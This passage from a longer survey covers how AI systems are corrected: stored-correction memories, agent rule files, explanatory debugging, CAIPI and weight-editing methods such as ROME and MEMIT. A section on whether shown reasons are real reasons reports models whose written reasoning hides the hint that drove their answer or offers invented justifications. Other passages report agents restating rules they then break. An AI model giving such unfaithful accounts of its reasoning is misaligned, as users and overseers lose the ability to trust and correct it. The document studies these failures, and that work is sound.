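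The simulated teacher also never had to do the hardest parts of the job, finding a fault and wording a repair, because it always had a correct and relevant fact ready. The test questions often needed the same core facts as the training questions. The original QuaRTz split avoided this overlap, so Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reshuffled the questions to create it.

The OBQA figures also suggest that teaching had many side effects. It turned 74 wrong answers into right ones, but the total number right rose by only 22, from 363 to 385, so about 52 answers that had been right must have become wrong. SEEK would have shown an expert such losses before the expert saved a change, whereas TeachMe retried only the question the user was correcting. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues concede that the effects of adding knowledge this way are "not fully predictable".

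They also examined 50 of the questions that TeachMe still got wrong after teaching. In 27 of them, the necessary fact was in memory but the search had missed it. One question was whether a toad, a snake, a turtle or a skunk is warm-blooded. The memory contained the fact that mammals are warm-blooded, but the question didn't include the word "mammal", and TeachMe chose the toad.

The experiment with real users was much smaller. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues picked 31 OBQA questions that depended on five core facts and that TeachMe mostly got wrong. Eight people from their organization each corrected five of these, one per fact, in 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's score on the other 26 questions rose from 38 to 55 percent.

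That is better evidence than anyone collected for Teiresias, because the users may well have included several people who hadn't built the program, and the test used questions they hadn't corrected. But all 26 test questions concerned the same five facts, so the experiment couldn't show how teaching affected answers to unrelated questions. Even on these questions, seven of the 208 answers went from right to wrong. In one case, TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe water. After teaching, it retrieved a user's sentence about animals navigating by magnetic patterns, which had nothing to do with gills but changed the scores enough that TeachMe answered penguins instead.

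### What TeachMe took from the older systems

It apparently took very little from Teiresias or Convince, since the paper describes neither. The paper credits its memory to a system that Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues described in *BeliefBank* (2021). That system stored a language model's own answers, changed those that conflicted with others, and showed the model relevant ones when it answered new questions.

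TeachMe still resembles Teiresias. Both programs start from one wrong answer, show the user the reasoning behind it, accept a correction and try again. When TeachMe finds no answer, it can list the facts it considered, much as Teiresias listed rules that had failed. But Teiresias also compared a new rule with existing ones on the same topic. TeachMe has no such step, and the TeachMe paper lists conflicting facts in memory as an unsolved problem.

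The programs differ most in how they use a correction. A new MYCIN rule applied to every patient who fit it, but TeachMe uses a stored sentence only if the search finds it and the model then bases its chosen argument on it. TeachMe can therefore store a correction that has no effect, without warning the user.

### Stored corrections in current assistants

Many AI assistants now store corrections in a similar way, and the gains can be large when the same problems recur. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had AI agents attempt 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for next time. With these rules, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 percent, and Mistral Large's rose to 2.6 times its original level. When the agent was told only whether each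 attempt had succeeded, Mistral Large's rate rose to 1.6 times its original level.

Because the rules were in English, one model could also use rules collected by another. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from reading the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. These results probably show the method at its best, since the corrections were automatic and always right, and the agents repeated the same tasks. Tablan and his co-authors also work for the company that makes the memory system.

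People can benefit too. In a study with 19 participants, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared assistants with and without a memory of how each person liked to work. By the third session, conversations took six turns instead of ten in one setting and four instead of eight in another. Preferences carried over less well between different kinds of task.

But having a correction in front of it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that one person had given to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and change software. A typical correction was to clean up temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether the agent followed these preferences:

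| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections, found by a memory system called Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as plain text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with stated conditions and a checker | 70.1% |

Agents broke nearly half of the rules even when they had all the relevant ones, so better search would have solved only part of the problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. MYCIN's engine couldn't fail to apply a rule in this way. In response, Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which stores each correction with its conditions and exceptions and checks the agent's work against the correction where possible. In a test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 39 percent of exchanges with TellOnce, compared with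 93 percent with Mem0.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports a less discouraging result. Coding agents followed the instructions in a project's guidance file well, for example by running more tests and using the project's own tools. However, the files raised costs without making the agents noticeably better at solving the tasks. These instructions may be easier to follow than TellOnce's because they concern the work itself, while a preference about temporary files is easy to neglect once the code runs.

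A model may also fail to use a correction it has just received. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resisted outside feedback even after several chances to correct an answer. Varying how they generated answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Explaining a correction is also still hard, although users no longer need a special notation. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), people often gave feedback as vague as "make it better" because they couldn't put into words what was wrong. Some stopped giving feedback. One participant, after learning that a kind of task took seven prompts, said "I probably won't even try anymore". Stanford's specialists had also found correction too much work, but they could at least recognize a right answer.

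### Outdated and conflicting corrections

A memory that only grows will eventually contain several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses the cyclist Peter Sagan as an example. If one stored sentence gives his team as Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one as TotalEnergies, both match a question about his current team equally well. BM25, the search method in TeachMe, ranked an outdated sentence first for 59 percent of 468 such questions.

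Choosing the newer of the top two sentences put the current one first 94 percent of the time. But the model still read the old sentence too, which can make it much less accurate. Murshed compared a memory that deleted old versions with one that kept them, making sure both always ranked the same sentence first. When the sentences had no dates, one model was 30 percentage points less accurate with the memory that kept old versions, and another was 66 points less accurate.

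Deleting the old version is safer, but the program has to recognize that two sentences are about the same fact. A method that looked for full names ranked the current fact first 97 percent of the time. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17 percent. MYCIN avoided this problem because it kept a list of rules for each clinical fact.

It is harder still when a new fact undermines an old one without mentioning it. If a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes, at least for a while. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 situations in which new information made an old memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly.

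The wording of the user's question made a big difference. When the old and new information concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92 percent of the time if asked directly whether the old information still held. Its score fell to 30 percent if the question assumed the old information was still true. Changes with indirect consequences, like the broken leg, were harder with either wording.

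A belief network would carry such a change along its links, as it did when Holmes revised his estimate of burglaries. A list of sentences has no links, so a program has to work out the consequences either when it stores a new sentence or when it answers a question. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this when it stores a sentence, marking old entries that no longer hold. The prototype raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, although they designed it with this kind of failure in mind.

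Programmers often skip the search and keep their corrections in one text file, such as CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads whenever it starts work. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers, 78 percent of whom said they changed these rules mainly to correct the AI's errors. They usually added a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. This seems to help in the short term. In 160 rule changes that the paper checked, the share of the project's files and code that complied with the rule rose from 49 to 72 percent after the change.

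Ripple-down rules also grew by additions, but each exception applied to only a limited set of cases. A prohibition in a text file can affect everything the agent does unless its author thinks to limit it.

These files also tend to keep growing. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked instruction files in 1,867 software projects and found that the number of instructions more than tripled over a file's lifetime. Only 0.9 percent of the instructions came with a reason, which MYCIN's tetracycline rule also lacked. Chakrabarti attributes the growth to people not daring to delete a rule once nobody remembers why it is there.

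An experiment by Chakrabarti supports this explanation. Language models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds, with or without comments recording why each instruction was there. Without comments, the sets ended up about three times as long as necessary. With comments, they were only 1.4 percent too long and worked equally well. People might behave differently from language models, but this is the clearest test so far of Clancey's argument that rules without reasons are hard to change.

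Some old corrections turn out to be unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recreated five past mistakes by coding agents, with and without the fixes that had followed them. A newer model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the mistake didn't recur even without the fix. This was one person's project with three runs per condition, so it is only suggestive. Still, it suggests that stored corrections may need to be rechecked when the model changes. MYCIN's experts didn't face this task because their inference engine rarely changed, whereas a company may replace the language model behind an assistant several times a year.

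*Semantic Commit* (2025) argues that people need help noticing when a new instruction conflicts with a stored one and deciding what to do about it. EMYCIN and ONCOCIN's rule checker warned of such conflicts decades earlier, but their rules had a fixed form that a program could compare. Conflicts between English instructions are harder to detect because two sentences can conflict without sharing a word.

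### Whether the reasons shown are the reasons used

Correcting a program through its explanations makes sense only if the explanations show what produced the answer. MYCIN's explanations did, because its WHY command displayed the actual rules, and changing a rule changed the computation.

TeachMe comes fairly close to this, because its answer is always the conclusion of the argument it displays. But the model scores the arguments, and nobody can inspect how. In a sample of 50 answers that teaching had corrected, 12 rested on an incoherent argument. One concluded that dunes can be made of the same thing as castles, partly because some birds and some rabbits live in forests. The answer was right, so a user would have had little reason to look at the argument.

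Most current assistants have a looser connection between reasons and answers. Many write out their reasoning before answering, but nothing ensures that the answer depends on it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a user's suggestion that one option is right. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent.

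*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but the exact figures are uncertain, since Young had found earlier that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

A user who reads only a model's final answer may also miss the influence of a hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of their final answers did. Suppose a student suggests option B, and an assistant chooses B because of the suggestion but justifies it with a false claim about chemistry. The student may correct the chemistry and store the correction, but another careless suggestion could still mislead the assistant.

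People may struggle to find a fault even when they can read the complete reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. The participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a given step if removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

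This test is demanding and may understate how well people can spot a false premise. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which few readers would pick. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to correct a model through its written reasoning, because the sentence that looks responsible for a mistake may have had no influence on it.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to reflect a model's real process when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier problems, a model may settle on an answer early and keep producing reasons for it.

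A user can test a model's stated reason by correcting it and asking again, as the user with the penny did. If the answer changes, the correction had some effect. If it doesn't, the stated reason may never have affected the answer, or the model may have failed to use the correction, and the user can't easily tell which.

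## Correcting a learned model by changing the model itself

TeachMe stored users' corrections in a list and did not change its language model. A correction can also change the learned model itself, so the system doesn't have to search for the correction later. Researchers have mainly tried two ways to do this. In the first, a user corrects the reasons behind a model's answer, and the model learns from that. In the second, a program rewrites a single fact in a language model's weights.

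### EluciDebug: changing the weight of a word

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants her colleague Bob's emails in the "sports" folder if they mention hockey and in the "project" folder if they are about work. With an ordinary learning program, she could only move messages by hand and hope the program learned to sort by topic rather than sender. EluciDebug shows her the words it uses and lets her change them.

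The program is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For each folder, it estimates

probability of a word = (its count + its extra count) / (all counts + all extra counts).

The extra count is normally 1, which keeps a word that is new to a folder from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user raise it by dragging a bar. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey folder, and 4 of those are "goalie". With an extra count of 1 for each word, the probability of "goalie" is 5/100, or 0.05. If the user raises its extra count to 10, the probability rises to 14/109, or about 0.13. To classify a message, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words, allows for the size of each folder, and picks the folder with the highest result.

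Even here, a correction has side effects. The words share one total, so the probability of another word that occurs 4 times in the hockey folder drops from 0.05 to 0.046. The model also counts words that tend to occur together, such as "Stanley" and "Cup", as separate evidence, much like overlapping rules in MYCIN.

But EluciDebug showed users the effects of their changes at once. It highlighted every message whose predicted folder had just changed, marked changes in confidence with arrows, and let users undo as many changes as they wanted. Unlike SEEK's stored cases, most of EluciDebug's messages had no known answer, so users had to judge for themselves whether a change was an improvement.

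Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to teach it to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from five labeled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version that gave no explanations and only let them label messages. The accuracy score below is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed messages and false alarms.

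| Average result | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy, using the program's selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, using every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the program worked, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program removed most of its ten original words and added about 34 others. Each of their actions improved accuracy about twice as much as an action in the other group. But when the classifier could use every word, half an hour of plain labeling worked better. Correcting the reasons therefore seems most useful to someone like Alice, who has too few emails from Bob to label.

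On the test of understanding, most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although the full program displayed the effect of folder size beside each prediction. Davis had thought a brief explanation would be enough for experts to understand MYCIN, a much more complicated program.

Kulesza and colleagues cite neither Teiresias nor any other expert system. The closest item in their references is a 2002 review of ways to explain belief networks, which they cite as an example of models that need little simplification. *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), an earlier paper by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, noted that little research had explored how end users could debug machine-learned programs. That was fair for learned programs, but Davis had already demonstrated the basic exchange, in which a program shows its reasons and a person corrects them, in the 1970s.

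### CAIPI: the right answer for the wrong reason

A list of word weights is easy to read, but a neural network has nothing comparable to show. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, present a method called CAIPI that works with almost any classifier:

1. The program picks an unlabeled example, often one it is unsure about, and predicts the label.
2. A separate tool called LIME estimates which parts of the example mattered. It makes many altered versions, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.
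3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but LIME points to something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part.
4. For each marked part, CAIPI makes new training examples. They are copies with the same label, but with the marked part changed, for instance at random.
5. The model trains again with the new examples included.

After step 4, the marked part is no longer correlated with the label, so training pushes the model to rely on something else. The user never edits the weights. CAIPI also handles correct predictions made for the wrong reason, which Teiresias missed because it began its search only when the diagnosis was wrong.

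Teso and Kersting tested the new training examples on 70,000 small images of fashion products in ten classes. Each image had a small patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, the network got 97.8 percent of the training images right but only 48.2 percent of the test images. With one altered copy of each training image, it got 82.1 percent of the test images right, and with five it got 85.8 percent. Its score on the training images fell slightly because it could no longer rely on the patch.

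A program, rather than a person, supplied these corrections for every image, and they were always correct and complete. In the paper's only study with people, 17 students watched a program learn a rule about tiny images but did not correct it. When the program's explanations came to match the right rule, 65 percent believed it had learned the rule, compared with 35 percent when they saw no explanations and 12 percent when the explanations stayed wrong. The study gives evidence about trust, but it did not test whether the students could correct a model.

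In another experiment, an image counted as positive if its four corners had the same color, or if three pixels at the top all had different colors. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels didn't show which rule to learn. Holmes had faced the same difficulty with his two repairs for the burglar alarm. Marking irrelevant pixels pushed one type of classifier toward whichever rule the simulated user wanted. It had little effect on another type, even though the corrections were right, because that type couldn't easily represent rules about only a few pixels.

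LIME's explanations are also approximations. Two runs can give different reasons for the same prediction, so Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the parts that appeared most often. A user might still correct a reason that the model never relied on, which couldn't happen with MYCIN's WHY command.

A follow-up, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), applied this kind of correction to plant research. According to analytica-world's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, a network had detected a plant disease very accurately while relying on parts of the images that plant experts considered irrelevant. After the correction it used relevant parts, but its detection rate fell slightly, so anyone judging by that rate alone would have rejected the correction.

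Teso and Kersting don't cite expert systems either. They describe earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues as limited to simple models. They also cite explanation-based learning, a 1980s method in which a program generalizes from one example by proving why it is correct, but object that non-experts find such proofs hard to follow. Later work in this line includes Slany's thesis *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), which generalizes CAIPI.

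### How ROME rewrites a fact

CAIPI changes a model through more training, while knowledge editing methods try to change one fact directly. A well-known example is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

Researchers first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal numbers. Then they ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded numbers at a single place, to see how much this helped. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one place in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

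ROME changes one weight matrix, W, in such a layer. Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a memory, an idea they take from work published in 1972. A list of numbers called a key, k, stands for the subject. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which holds what the model recalls about the subject. To change a fact, ROME does the following:

1. It computes the key for the subject, averaged over 50 short random contexts.
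2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. It replaces W with

W + (v - Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The term v - Wk is the difference between ROME's target value and the model's current value. C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and helps limit the change's effect on them. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. When the model multiplies the new matrix by k, the fraction cancels and the result is exactly v.

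The formula also gives the side effects inside that layer. For another subject with key j, the value shifts by the same gap, v - Wk, multiplied by

(C⁻¹k)ᵀj / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

If this number is 0, the edit doesn't affect the other subject's value. In a simplified example without C, where k is (1, 0) and j is (0.6, 0.8), the number is 0.6, so the other subject gets 60 percent of a change meant for the first. Real keys have thousands of entries, and nobody can tell from two subjects' names how much their keys overlap. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces side effects to closeness inside the model, which can differ from what people consider related.

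ROME does its "locating" in advance. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, it edits a fixed layer chosen from averaged results, such as layer 6 in the model GPT-J. Unlike Teiresias, it doesn't search for the cause of a particular mistake. The user supplies only the subject and the new answer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false facts, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Some other methods did worse, including two that also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine after the edit about Curie.

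Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and didn't recommend it for large-scale use. They also found that its edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model recalls about the Space Needle doesn't change what it recalls about Seattle's landmarks.

### Whether related facts follow

That limit matters because most facts have consequences. If the musician Prince turns out to have another brother, that brother also has Prince as a sibling, but Prince's mother stays the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of such consequences, which they call ripple effects. They counted only successful edits and only questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit.

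The table shows average scores for GPT-2 with three methods. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once.

| What the test checks after an edit adds a brother for Prince | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| The brother has Prince as a sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The model can give the profession of Prince's new sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
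| The model can name the new sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

The first row is the most worrying, because the model had known those answers and they should not have changed. The methods did much better when a question used another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson.

Facts about well-known subjects were especially difficult to edit. With ROME on GPT-J, logical consequences like the one in the second row were correct 53.8 percent of the time for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent of the time for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. If so, the facts that users are most likely to notice and correct may be the hardest to edit without leaving related facts wrong.

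The best method in the comparison changed no weights. It put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that", which is similar to how TeachMe uses a stored correction. It beat ROME by 29 points on the model LLaMA. In 71 percent of 200 failures with this method on LLaMA, the model declined to answer, compared with 45 percent for ROME, which more often gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

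A correction carries through to related conclusions more reliably in a rule base than in a language model. In Albert Hall's case, adding one rule to MYCIN corrected all three errors. An edit to a language model's weights changes the stored fact, but facts that people would derive from it may be stored separately and stay unchanged.

### One edit and a thousand edits

Early results for single edits were often close to perfect. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that this was largely due to how researchers had tested the models. They usually gave the model the correct answer so far and had it predict only the next word, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the edited models had to write and finish answers themselves, they often went wrong after a good start. Asked when April Fools'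 Day ends, one began correctly with April 1st and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues retested six editing methods on ordinary questions that the models had got wrong, and used another language model to judge the answers. For Llama-2-7b-chat, single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in the older kind of test. The researchers also made 1,000 edits in sequence to the same copy of the model.

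| Method | Right after a single edit | Right after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on each fact (FT-M) | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME, in a refined version | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

No method both learned the new facts and preserved the old ones. GRACE preserved the old facts because it keeps its edits in a separate component, but those edits rarely produced the right answer. In a smaller test of MEMIT, later edits quickly damaged earlier ones. A correction that worked when the user checked it could therefore be lost a few dozen corrections later.

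*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that small unintended changes can add up over a series of edits and that later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. Tests of single edits can't reveal these problems because researchers normally restore the original model before each new edit. MYCIN's weak rules also added up, but a new rule didn't erase an old one.

Newer methods do better in some tests. AlphaEdit adds a constraint intended to keep edits from affecting unrelated knowledge. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tried it on a reasoning model based on Llama. After a series of edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave 46 percent of the new facts correctly, compared with 1 percent for ROME. But it could use the facts in further reasoning only 7.6 percent of the time. SCR, a method that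 looks up stored facts without changing the weights, scored 90 percent on the facts and 45 percent on the reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also found a problem specific to reasoning models. After an edit, the model could begin with the new answer but return to the old one in its written reasoning. Sometimes it invented an explanation to reconcile the two.

They propose a mathematical reason for the wider damage. A model's internal signals vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. What matters is

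relative change = size of the change / usual size of the signal in that direction.

A change of 0.01 is negligible in a direction where signals are usually around 10, but it is ten times the usual signal in a direction where they are around 0.001. Repeated edits can accumulate in these weak directions. Larger relative changes were associated with fewer successful edits for ROME and MEMIT, but not significantly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their framework a testable hypothesis, which seems right.

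The evidence on longer series of edits is mixed. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested a method called RoSE on up to 40 consecutive edits. On one model, RoSE led the other methods throughout, but on Llama its overall score fell from 67.3 percent at 20 edits to 59.2 percent at 40. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies a technique for long series called lifelong normalization, so it is too early to conclude that every method must fail as edits accumulate.

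### Damage that the usual tests miss

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) examines facts that nobody had edited. Anand gave models a question with a passage that either agreed or conflicted with what the model had learned, and measured which answer it favored. This matters because many assistants combine their own knowledge with documents they look up.

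The model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.75 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam both before and after 1,000 cautious edits made with LoRA, a form of further training. But among the quarter of decisions where it was most confident about which source to believe, its error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. When Anand had it answer questions from a mix of correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy was 47.1 percent after the edits, down from 59.2 percent before them. Random changes of the same size to the weights caused almost none of this harm, so something about the edits themselves caused it.

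Anand also found that three of the five combinations of model and method he tested had dropped to the level of guessing on the exam after 1,000 edits. One of them, AlphaEdit on Qwen, scored 27.5 percent on questions with four options, although Ren and colleagues had found that AlphaEdit preserved a Llama-based model's reasoning well after 100 edits. The standard measure of editing success, which covers only the edited facts, stayed at 100 percent, so a model can apparently pass it after losing most of its general ability.

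### Side effects in weights and in rules

Like Clancey's umbrella rules, changes to a model's weights can look harmless one at a time and do damage together. MEMIT spreads each edit over five layers, and Anand applied each layer's change separately. Each change alone barely affected how the model weighed documents against memory. The five separate effects added up to a reduction of about 3 percent in how much the model's preferences varied between facts, while applying all five changes together reduced that variation by 38 percent.

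Someone who suspected that a rule change in MYCIN had a side effect could look for it with the WHY and HOW commands. A bad rule about *Streptococcus* could change a prescription, but it couldn't damage the inference engine or the program's ability to ask questions. In a language model, the weights that store facts also help produce everything else, so editing a fact about one person can damage unrelated skills. Ripple-down rules let users check where an exception applied, but no editing method for language models lets them check the limits of an edit.

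The weights can be inspected to some extent. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME changes a matrix in such a simple way that the change can help identify which layer someone has edited. A maintainer can also save a copy of the old weights and restore it. Removing one old edit while keeping the later ones is harder, because ROME calculates every later edit from weights that already include the old one.

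The big advantage over the older systems is that edits are easier to test. SEEK had only 121 stored cases, while Yang and colleagues tested single edits on more than 10,000 questions for each of three models. A maintainer could run thousands of questions before accepting a change. A program could also reject any edit that lowered the score, as SEEK2 did with changes to its rules.

Someone still has to decide what the right answers are after a correction. To test the ripple effects of edits, Cohen and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 54 kinds of relation, such as "mother" and "sibling". The model had no readable rules to check, so they built a small rule base, listing by hand which other relations depend on each one and writing logical rules for working out the new answers. It covers only facts within two steps of the edit, so it wouldn't show whether giving France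 a new capital had also changed the model's answer about Poland's population.

The evaluations also leave out the person making the correction. A program supplied each edit as a subject, a relation and a new answer, so nobody had to notice a mistake or work out its cause. A physician who disagreed with a diagnosis might not be able to reduce the objection to one wrong fact, and Victor Yu's confusion of likely organisms with organisms worth treating would not have fitted that form. Most of the models tested were also small by current standards, with 20 billion weights or fewer. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled ripple effects better in larger models, so it could work better in today's largest ones, but users of commercial assistants generally can't edit the weights to test this.
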